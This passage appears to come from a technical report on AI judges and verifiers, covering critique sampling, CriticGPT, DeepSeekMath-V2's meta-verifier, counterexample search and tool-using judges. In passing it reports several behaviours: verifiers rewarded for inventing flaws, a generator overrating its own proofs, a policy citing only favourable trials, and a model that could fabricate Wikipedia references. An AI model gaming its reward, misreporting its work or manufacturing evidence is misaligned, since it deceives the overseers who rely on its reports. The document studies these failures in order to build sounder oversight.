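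Weaver still falls 4.2 points short of a perfect selector on average, and 8.9 points short on GPQA Diamond. Part of this gap may be impossible to close. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so 100 attempts will often include a right answer that the model guessed, with no sound reasoning for a verifier to recognise. But Weaver also struggled on a harder maths set, AIMO 2024, where few of the attempts were right. This is the low-s case, in which most of the answers that even a fairly good judge accepts are wrong. Adding verifiers brought diminishing gains because they shared biases on hard questions, whereas the equation assumes independence.

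Running more than 30 verifiers on every answer also takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for checking by up to 99.97%. However, they trained a separate small model for each task and tested it on held-out questions from the same benchmark, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

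Combining verifiers helped much less in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026). With eight candidate solutions, groups of verifiers from the same model family beat their members' average by only about 1 to 2.6 points. A learned combination of nine verifier scores reached 52.26%, below the best single verifier's 59.26%, partly because the weak verifiers diluted the strong one and training data was limited. A panel of copies of the policy would be closer to these same-family groups than to Weaver, which could draw on many different models.

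## Searching for flaws by sampling critiques and counterexamples

When a policy makes many attempts at a task, its judge can sample several critiques of the result, or generate many test inputs if the result is a program, and reject it if any of them exposes a real flaw. One real flaw is enough to make a proof or program incorrect, so one valid critique among many bad ones is enough to justify rejection, as long as there is a way to identify the valid one.

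### Sixteen critiques and a second check

Suppose that one critique of a flawed output names a real flaw with probability q, and one critique of a sound output reports a flaw that isn't there with probability e. If the judge samples k independent critiques and rejects the output when any of them reports a flaw, then

share of flawed outputs caught = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

share of sound outputs flagged = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

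Suppose each critique has a 20% chance of finding a real flaw in a flawed output and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound one. If the critiques are independent, 16 of them catch 97% of flawed outputs but also flag 56% of sound ones. The 97% excludes flawed outputs that are rejected only for a wrong reason.

A second model call can remove most of these false alarms by checking each reported flaw against the output. If this check keeps 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones, the chance that a critique reports a real flaw that passes the check is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, and the chance that it reports a false flaw that passes is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%.

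| Critiques | Flawed outputs caught | Sound outputs flagged | Caught, with second check | Flagged, with second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 55% | 2% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% | 96% | 8% |
| 64 | More than 99.9% | 96% | More than 99.9% | 27% |

At 16 critiques, the second check reduces detection only slightly, because when it drops a real finding, other critiques usually make up for it. It also makes rejections much more reliable. If one output in ten is flawed, 58% of rejected outputs are really flawed with the check, compared with 16% without it. But false alarms still build up as the number of critiques grows, so going from 16 to 64 mostly adds mistakes.

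A second check can plausibly be this accurate because confirming a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it. Recursive reward modeling relies on the same assumption.

Filtering also matters when the policy uses critiques to revise its work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Over 16 attempts, the larger model solved 83.8% of the questions at least once without critiques and 90.4% when it revised each answer using a critique. When the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the figure fell to 83.3%. A critic can therefore be much weaker than the policy and still help, but bad critiques can cancel the benefit.

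### Flaws that every critique misses

The formulas assume that each critique has the same independent chance of finding the flaw. In practice, some flaws are easy for a given critic and others are nearly invisible to it. Suppose it finds half of all flaws 40% of the time and the other half never. A single critique still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but 16 critiques catch only

0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁶) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 50%

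and no number of further critiques can raise this. As with coverage, variation in difficulty makes repeated tries less effective than the average suggests.

Repeated critiques flag fewer sound outputs when the false alarms are concentrated in a few of them. If every sound output has a 5% chance of a false alarm per critique, 16 critiques flag about 56% of sound outputs. If a tenth of them have a 50% chance and the rest have none, 16 critiques flag only about 10%. But these concentrated false alarms may be harder to remove, because a copy of the critic used as a second check could share the misunderstanding that caused them.

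A developer can look for blind spots by running the same test as for reasoning budgets but varying the number of critiques. If the share of known flaws that the critic finds levels off well below 100%, more samples from the same critic will not help much, but a different prompt, model or method might.

### Early critics of summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) directly tested whether a model can describe the mistakes it can detect in its own work. The researchers jointly trained the same models to summarise some aspect of a text, detect whether a summary has flaws, and write critiques, so that any information the summariser had about mistakes would also be available to the critic. This reasoning is close to the argument from copying.

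They then compared three abilities on a common scale:

- **Generation.** The average quality of one answer.
- **Discrimination.** The quality of the better of two answers, when the model chooses by estimating how likely each is to contain a flaw.
- **Critique.** The quality of the better of two answers, when the model criticises both and a person chooses the one whose critique is less serious, ignoring invalid critiques.

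Discrimination and critique both beat generation unless a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, discrimination also beat critique, and larger models did not close the gap. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not express as critiques. On three of the four synthetic tasks, the gap may have shrunk as models grew. Discrimination was better on a logic puzzle, but critique was better on addition and reading comprehension.

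The comparison is not entirely fair to discrimination. A person rejects invalid critiques, so the model can try critiques it has little confidence in, which Saunders and colleagues call a bit of search against the ground truth. The discriminator doesn't get this help. However, it may pick up cues unrelated to particular flaws, such as a careless labeller's writing style, so some of the knowledge that a model fails to express may not be worth expressing.

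In another experiment, sampling several critiques did help people find flaws. Labellers reviewed summaries either alone or with eight model critiques sampled at different levels of randomness. Some summaries contained a hard-to-detect flaw that their author had planted. Labellers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model critiques. The summary's author considered about the same share of the labellers' critiques valid in both cases, 73% alone and 71% with help.

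CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic that OpenAI trained to review code, also chose among many candidate critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and then rate critiques of it. They used the ratings to train a reward model, which they used to train the critic. The training reduced how often the critic missed the inserted bugs. By what they call a naive extrapolation, achieving the same reduction through pre-training would have taken about 30 times as much compute. A copy of a model that has been trained to criticise code can therefore be a much better judge than a copy that has only been trained to write it.

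The search over critiques worked in four rounds. The scaffold made the critic quote part of the code and comment on it, sampled four continuations, and kept the two that the reward model scored highest. In each later round, it extended both survivors in four ways, so it produced 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates in all. It then chose the candidate with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

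A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more invented bugs and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by changing λ, without retraining the critic, but they did not know which balance would be best for training a policy. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

Teams of contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that did not exist, a better trade-off than models achieved by themselves. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly served as a second check.

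In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of flawless-rated answers. Part of this difference may come from which answers CriticGPT flagged. The code in the main tests was also short and came without a repository, so these figures are weak evidence about long agent runs.

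### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the meta-verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs, replaces the human in the second check with another model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a *verifier*. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

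Under this reward, a verifier can invent a fatal flaw in a proof that deserves 0, score the proof 0, and still get full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to read the verifier's analysis and judge whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing an issue lowered the reward even when the score was right.

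The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from the meta-verifier. Some of the gain could therefore reflect biases in that scoring.

The proof generator starts each round of training from the verifier's weights. Even so, when Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They responded by rewarding the generator for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs:

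reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment

If the proof is worthless, the generator gets no reward for claiming it is perfect, but up to 0.24 for accurately admitting the flaw. It gets the most reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before submitting the proof.

A stronger generator makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier needs new training examples, and experts take longer and longer to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling with this rule:

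1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the model makes m separate assessments of whether the issue is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis contains a valid issue, the proof receives a 1.
5. In all other cases, the developer discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

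The rule uses majority voting only in step 2, where it probably helps, because most single assessments should be right.

The value of k determines how much evidence the rule needs to reject a proof. In the example with 16 critiques and a second check, setting k at 2 means the rule correctly marks 81% of flawed proofs as flawed and wrongly marks only 0.3% of sound ones. It passes 4% of the flawed proofs and sets aside the remaining 15%, along with 7% of the sound ones. A developer collecting training data can easily set aside doubtful proofs, but a judge that has to decide about one particular proof cannot do this as freely.

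This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

For the hardest problems, the finished generator both writes and checks the proofs, so a model is judging a copy of itself. It starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. In each round, it takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report issues. It writes a revised proof for each pair and adds these 512 proofs to the pool. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 of its analyses, or after 16 rounds.

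Passing 64 analyses is strong evidence only against flaws that a single analysis has a reasonable chance of catching. A flaw that a single analysis catches 5% of the time has a 4% chance of getting past all 64, but one caught 1% of the time has a 53% chance. A search over hundreds of proofs is also likely to turn up some with flaws that all 64 analyses missed, just as best-of-n turns up answers that the judge overrates, so it matters who graded the final proofs.

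| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025, 6 problems | 5 solved, 83.3% of the points | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | 4 solved and 1 partly solved, 73.8% of the points | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024, 12 problems | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points | Mathematical experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's DeepThink (IMO Gold) on the basic half, competitive with it on the advanced half | DeepSeek's own experts |
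| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of maths | Its own verifier |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times | Its own verifier |

The expert-graded results are impressive, given that the best human score on Putnam 2024, an American undergraduate competition, was 90. Shao and colleagues also report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and that when the model failed to solve a problem, it could typically identify the real issues in its proof. This suggests that undetected flaws were rare in these contests, though the contests had only 24 problems in total.

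The last two rows are much weaker evidence. The generator trained against versions of the same verifier, so it may have learned what the verifier overlooks. The verifier's grades in those rows also came from majority votes over 8 or 32 analyses, and a majority vote tends to miss any flaw that most of the analyses miss.

### Rejecting a proof on any reported flaw

A simpler method leaves out the second check. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model check the same proof several times and rejected it if the model reported an error in any check.

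Rejecting on any reported error preserves objections that only a few checks raise, which a majority vote would discard. In the experiments, majority voting barely changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy, as Pandit and colleagues had also found on Hard2Verify. Rejecting on a single objection improved it steadily as the number of checks grew. This rule relies on false alarms being rare. Huang and colleagues argue that they are, because current models usually give sound reasons before they point to an error.

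Two other methods are designed to make the checks differ from one another. In the *vertical* method, each check concentrates on a different short section of the proof. The *progressive* method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and the first check usually finds an obvious mistake. The progressive method gave the best accuracy for the compute it used. With GPT-5-mini, it also improved accuracy more per token than longer reasoning did.

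On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, the progressive method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%. The share of correct proofs that it passed fell from 92% to 85%.

Some of that fall may come from errors in the labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed by hand 50 proofs that human graders had marked correct and that GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Pro Preview had rejected. The model had found a critical error in 27 proofs and a minor error in 15, all missed by the graders, and its objection was baseless in only 8. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. It may therefore be reasonable to reject a proof for any flaw a strong judge reports, without a second check, but a weak judge's objections need one.

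### Inputs that break a program

With code, a judge can often have a computer do the second check. If a trusted program can supply the right output, the judge can run it and the program being judged on the same input to see whether that input exposes a bug, which almost eliminates false alarms. The judge still has to find an input that does.

REFUTE, a benchmark introduced in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, early 2025), measures whether models can find counterexamples to wrong programs. It contains 324 wrong programs from contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. A model receives the problem and a wrong program, and has to write code that prints an input on which the program fails. A script checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, and a correct program supplies the expected output.

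| Model | Problems solved (estimated) | Programs refuted, simple prompt | Programs refuted, shown the correct solution | Programs refuted, able to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

o3-mini reached 8.9% with worked examples in the prompt. Access to the correct solution hardly helped it, so solving the problems was not its only difficulty.

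The gap between solving and refuting is real in these results, but the comparison exaggerates it. Sinha and colleagues estimated the share of problems solved from the models' contest ratings instead of testing them. They also chose incorrect programs that were hard to refute, giving priority to those that had passed all the contest's original tests before another contestant broke them and removing those that random inputs broke within a minute. A policy's ordinary bugs are probably easier to expose, but the bugs left after it has sampled many programs and submitted one that passes its tests may be much like those in REFUTE.

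Changing the search method helped more than repeating the same search. Sinha and colleagues told the models to write a generator of random inputs and a slow but simple solution to compare the programs against. With this method, o3-mini refuted 8.3% of the programs, no more than before, but these included 6% of the set that its other attempts had missed. The method often failed because the simple solution was wrong. When the expected outputs came from a correct solution instead, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%.

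These models are old, and newer agents search more systematically. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that studies a particular program, runs small experiments on it, and then generates inputs designed to break it. The agent may, for example, build an extreme case to exhaust the program's memory, or find two different inputs to which a faulty hash function gives the same value. An attack succeeds only if the input is valid, the standard solution handles it correctly and the target program fails.

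Before attacking a program, CodeHacker tries to make its own checking tools fail. It feeds the tool that screens inputs invalid ones that it should reject and unusual but valid ones that it should accept, then repairs any faults. People still had to write or fix the tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for hard problems. Expert programmers inspected 600 of the resulting attacks and found them all valid. However, the method needs a standard solution, which a judge of new work usually does not have.

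Coding agents can also find bugs without seeing the program they are testing. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, gave agents the problem statement and one human solution, and had them write up to 50 test inputs per problem. The tests written by Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed confirmed bugs in 589 (2.9%) of a sample of 20,375 programs that AtCoder, another contest site, had accepted as correct.

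Codex's tests initially produced 729 reproducible failures, but Xie and colleagues withdrew 140 after further checks. They withdrew 125 because the supposedly buggy program agreed with most of a larger group of accepted programs, and 15 because the outputs differed only by rounding. Of the 125, 123 came from a single problem on which the eight reference solutions disagreed with the other accepted programs. These 123 false alarms came from one shared mistake, so counting them as independent evidence would have been misleading.

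Five agents, built on four different models, each found between 514 and 597 buggy programs, and together they found 906. Each agent therefore missed at least a third of the buggy programs that the group found. If the agents missed programs independently, these totals would imply about 914 buggy programs in all, with only about eight left to find. But if some programs are hard for all five agents for the same reason, the true number is higher, and the totals don't show by how much. They also don't show whether five runs of Codex would have done as well as five different agents.

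### Training the critic to pick the likeliest flaw

A critic trained to find flaws more often needs fewer critiques. If training raises q from 20% to 60% and the second check stays as accurate, three critiques catch 90% of flawed outputs and flag about 1.5% of sound ones.

In mathematics, *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains models to produce counterexamples that a formal proof checker can confirm, and reports that these models substantially outperform leading general models. Most of the training data comes from true theorems. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that the project made about 575,000 new statements, each by removing a condition from an existing theorem, and also found that training on counterexamples carried over to problems unlike those in the training set.

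Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train the critic and the policy against each other. Their starting point is that an output is correct only if it meets every requirement. Writing R(c) = 1 if the output meets requirement c and 0 if it does not, the output is correct when

min R(c) = 1, taken over every requirement c

Checking every requirement can take a lot of work or, for a program with endless possible inputs, be impossible. So the critic names one requirement that the policy's output probably fails, such as getting a doubtful fact right or handling an input that the code may not handle. An external validator checks only that requirement. The critic earns the reward if the output fails, and the policy earns it if the output passes. As the policy learns to avoid one kind of mistake, the critic has to look for another.

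Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies, checking the facts against Wikipedia. After training, 88.9% of the facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact. Training took 76,800 checks instead of 438,949. The trained model stated slightly fewer correct facts per biography (24.3 against 25.1), but also fewer wrong ones (3.0 against 3.8). The method also had the best average scores on code among those tested, using 9% of the training data.

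These scores measure the trained policy, so they are only indirect evidence that the critic finds more flaws. The method also depends on a validator with its own evidence, such as Wikipedia or a test run. If the validator were a copy giving only its opinion, the critic could be rewarded for naming flaws that merely seem plausible to the copy, much as DeepSeek's first verifier could be rewarded for inventing flaws.

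## When the policy has sources and tools that the judge lacks

The validator in RLAC could settle a disputed fact because it could check it against Wikipedia or a test run. Many judges have neither, even when the policy used both before it answered. A judge can lack the policy's evidence for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes the judge could get the same evidence but lacks the tool to do it. For example, a coding agent may have run tests that its reviewer could also run if the developer allowed it. The developer can fix this by giving the judge the tool. OpenAI's Codex reviewer improved when it gained access to the repository.

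Evidence can also change or disappear before the judge looks for it. If the policy quotes a price from a shop's website and the shop then raises it, a judge with the same browser may reject a correct answer. This judge needs a copy of the page as the policy saw it.

Finally, the policy may choose which evidence to show, so the evidence can all be genuine and still be one-sided. To detect this, a judge needs its own search or a record of what the policy read and left out.

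### Quotes chosen by the model

Researchers faced the problem of models choosing their own evidence when the judges were still people. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and quote passages, which became the references for its answer. People compared pairs of answers using those references, so they did not have to research every topic themselves. Nakano and colleagues argued that judging whether sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true.

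*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supported each answer with a single word-for-word quote from a page found through Google. Raters decided whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to convince them of the answer. On one set of factual questions, 80% of the answers passed both tests.

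The results were very different on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotes, but with a list of known right and wrong answers, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Having to support answers with quotes encourages this kind of error, because GopherCite has nothing to quote for the true answer if no one has written that Red Bull doesn't give people wings.

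Part of this gap comes from how raters understood "supported". Their comments suggest they often knew a claim was not literally true, and their training had not covered slogans or fiction. A more ordinary risk is an answer that cites one study and omits several failed attempts to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewarded the model for choosing references that raters would find convincing, even when they were not a fair sample. Both teams suggested having another model look for evidence against the answer, as in debate.

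Some true claims have no short quote to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which someone could prove only by checking every president. This claim, like the claim that a program has no bugs, is much easier to refute than to prove.

### Forty pages read, three cited

Suppose a policy reads 40 web pages, ten of which each describe a different trial of a supplement for colds. Three trials found a benefit and seven did not. The policy reports that the supplement shortens colds and cites only the three trials that found a benefit.

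| What the judge has | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Whether the answer is coherent and fits what the judge remembers | Whether the cited pages exist or support the answer |
| The three cited pages | Whether the policy quoted them accurately and whether they support the answer | Whether other trials disagree |
| Its own search | That other trials disagree, if it finds them | That no contrary trial exists, or which pages the policy read |

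The three pages are much weaker evidence than they seem. If someone had picked three of the ten trials at random, the chance of getting the three favourable ones would be

1 / C(10, 3) = 1/120

When the policy cites three favourable trials, the judge learns little more than that three exist, because the policy could have cited three whenever it had found at least that many. If three trials had been picked at random and all were favourable, they would be good evidence that most trials were favourable.

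Even a short search can expose the omission. If the judge reads m of the other 37 pages, picked at random, the chance that it finds at least one of the seven unfavourable trials is

1 − C(30, m) / C(37, m)

If seven of the 37 pages described an unfavourable trial, a judge that read five pages at random would have a 67% chance of finding at least one of the seven, and reading ten would raise the chance to 91%. If only one page described an unfavourable trial, reading five would give a 14% chance of finding it. A real search does not return random pages, and repeating the policy's queries may bring up the same favourable trials. The judge should therefore search specifically for evidence against the answer.

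If the judge finds the unfavourable trials, it can determine that the answer is misleading but not whether the policy had retrieved them too. The judge needs the list of 40 pages to check that, and a shortened record of the run may omit the list.

### Checking facts from memory

A judge with no tools has to rely on what it learned in training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied whether models are better at checking facts from memory than at producing them. They fine-tuned models from four open families on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and remained better at recognising it after further training on unrelated facts.

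The same gap appears in larger models on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right one 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If a policy is right half the time and a judge has these error rates, the share of accepted answers that are right is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 87%

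This is probably too optimistic for a copy of the policy. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, whereas a policy's weights already make its own wrong answers likely.

The gap also assumes that the policy and the judge both work from memory. Suppose the policy looks the scores up and is right 98% of the time, while the judge still relies on memory. The judge then wrongly rejects 19.6% of all answers and rightly rejects 1.8%, so about 92% of its rejections are mistakes. Producing the answer is now easier than checking it, because only the policy has a source.

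More reasoning does little to make up for lacking the source. Raising the reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve GPT-5.4's or Gemini 3's overall accuracy at checking facts. Using a judge from another developer may also help less than hoped. On share prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both more than 90% accurate, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance.

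Memory can also be out of date. After Davidson and colleagues trained the open models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one when checking answers. Leading models showed a weaker form of this with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week than if it was picked at random from the top ten. A judge working from memory may therefore pass an answer that used to be true.

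*The Future of Facts* does not test retrieval, where the model can look things up. Davidson and colleagues expect retrieval to avoid some of these problems, but they note that a model must still choose between the sources it finds, and that language models increasingly write those sources. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains reward models to search, argues that a judge can then rely on evidence instead of fluency, structure or length. With retrieval, the judge mainly has to read and weigh sources rather than remember the answer.

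### Judges that can inspect the result

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of judges with and without tools. They collected 516 agent trajectories from 155 tasks that involved searching the web, changing files and databases, or editing office documents. One kind of judge only read the trajectory, while the other could also browse the web, query the database, or open the document the policy had left behind.

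Shi and colleagues ran each of two models as both kinds of judge. In the table, F1 combines the share of accepted work that was successful with the share of successful work that the judge accepted. All figures are averages over seven kinds of task.

| Judge | F1 | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, reading only | 59.0 | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini, with tools | 72.4 | 26% | 29% |
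| DeepSeek-V3.2, reading only | 64.5 | 38% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools | 77.3 | 34% | 15% |

Tools raised F1 by about 13 points for both models. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools beat all the judges that only read, including the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1. But most of DeepSeek's gain came from no longer rejecting good work. It still accepted about a third of the failed work, so the F1 gain greatly overstates the benefit to a developer who mainly wants to catch failures.

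GPT-5 mini gained 18 to 31 points on office documents but only 2 to 7 on the other tasks. One plausible reason is that a list of clicks and keystrokes shows little of how a finished slide looks, while a record of file commands already contains much of what a judge needs. Tools may therefore matter most when the trajectory describes the result poorly.

In some cases, access to the environment did not help or made the judge worse:

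- Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7.
- GPT-5 mini's F1 on broad web searches fell from 60.8 to 51.1 in ReAct, a scaffold that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action. In the benchmark's usual scaffold it rose to 65.9.
- On web searches that required several linked steps, DeepSeek's F1 rose from 62.9 to 82.1, but its false acceptance rate also rose, from 20.6% to 36.1%.

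The result for broad searches is the least certain, because it comes from nine tasks, and Shi and colleagues took the correct labels from a vote among six language models.

Depending on the kind of task, 78% to 100% of DeepSeek's remaining mistakes came from misreading what a tool returned or reasoning badly about it, rather than from missing evidence. In one case, the policy had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge found seven pairs of duplicates and saw that one file from each pair had not been moved. It passed the work anyway because it considered the policy's reading of the instructions defensible.

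The judge scored higher when it could take more steps in the environment, but more reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. A developer with a limited budget might do better to spend it on letting the judge inspect more of the environment than on longer reasoning about the same observations.

### Training a judge to use its tools

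A judge can also learn when a tool is worth using. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges that write and run code. If an answer has to meet a word limit, for example, the judge can count the words instead of estimating. The reward for each verdict was

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × V)

Here C is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. V is 1 only if the judge follows the required format, its code runs without errors, and it uses the tool no more than three times. A right verdict with faulty code earns a tenth of the full reward, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge must avoid the tool to earn the full reward.

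The trained judges beat strong judges that only reasoned in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing two. The text-only judges were also trained differently, so the tool may not account for the whole gain. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, reports a more direct comparison, in which a tool for running code raised a judge's agreement with the correct verdicts from below 42% to about 72%. This gain is much larger, but it concerns code, where running the program is often the best available check. Xu and colleagues also cite a study by Findeis and colleagues in which the benefit of code execution and web search depended on the task.

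*EAVer* (2026) trains a model to search while it checks the claims in long answers. An optional final stage trains only the verdict, not the search, to reduce cases in which the model wrongly finds a claim supported. This stage targets the same weakness seen in many of DeepSeek's mistakes, which occurred after the judge had found the right evidence.

### Shared sources and altered environments

If the judge is given the same search engine as the policy, an unreliable page can mislead them both, and their agreement is then weak evidence that a claim is true. Menick and colleagues considered a list of trusted sites but thought it would not be enough, because even good sources contain errors and no list could cover every claim. A judge can reduce the risk by looking for sources that do not repeat the page the policy used, preferably the original data or document.

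The policy may even be able to create its own evidence, which a judge that searches for itself could then find and count as confirmation. Nakano and colleagues noted that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to produce a convincing reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. They therefore restricted WebGPT to sending search queries and following existing links. This kind of *read-only access* is equally useful for a judge.

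The other risk is that a judge will change what it is supposed to inspect. For instance, a judge that runs a test might overwrite the database rows it needs to check. Read-only access prevents this but also rules out many useful tests. A developer can instead give the judge a disposable copy of the environment. Shi and colleagues did this by replaying the policy's recorded actions in a separate environment for each trajectory.

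Replaying a policy's actions works only if they lead to the same state again. Shi and colleagues left out office tasks with unstable screens and searches for things like travel and shopping, where prices change quickly, so we can learn little from their results about how judges handle changed evidence. For such tasks, the scaffold can save each page or database result when the policy reads it. The scaffold should do the saving, because a policy that chose what to save would again be choosing the evidence.

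A saved page can show that the policy reported its source accurately, but the judge still needs its own search to find out whether the source was right. If the live page differs from the saved one, the judge should check the dates before treating the difference as the policy's mistake.

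## Judging long agent runs from partial or summarised records

A complete record of what an agent reads and does can be too long for a judge to read. Suppose a coding agent moves a company's customer database to a new server in 300 steps of about 2,000 tokens each, or 600,000 tokens in all. At step 40, it opens a long configuration file containing a note that the storage folder called "archive" is open to the public. At step 260, it saves a backup of the customer data to "archive". Opening the file was sensible and backups are routine, so neither step looks wrong by itself. A judge that can read only 100,000 tokens must find this mistake from a sixth of the record.

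### Why the whole run may not fit

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, lists context windows of 32,768 tokens for Qwen3-32B, 400,000 for GPT-5.2 and about a million for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of these three, only Gemini's could hold the whole example run.

A judge that is a copy of the policy has the same context window as the policy, but the run can be longer than that window because scaffolds often shorten the history as the agent works. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of shortening the history for coding agents. One replaces tool output more than ten turns old with a placeholder and keeps all the agent's reasoning and actions. The other has a model summarise the older turns. Both cut the cost of a run by about half in most of the five setups tested, and in four of them neither significantly reduced the number of issues solved. So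 a policy can complete a run without having all of it in its context at once, and a judge that reads the whole run at once may need a larger window than the policy did.

Images make the problem worse. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged agents that operate a desktop computer, using a screenshot of every step. Judging some runs required requests of about 500 megabytes, which only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors because the requests exceeded their limits on request size, number of images or context length.

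People cannot easily take over the judging. The OSWorld-Pro annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) asked people only to check errors a judge had already flagged, and this still took 20 to 30 minutes per run.

### How well judges use long records

A record that fits in the context window may still be too long for the judge to use well. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a judge reads a question, a text of up to 128,000 tokens and several answers, then picks or ranks the better ones. In a closer examination of four judges on pairs of answers, most did well when the text was under 1,000 tokens, and one was almost always right on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, no better than guessing.

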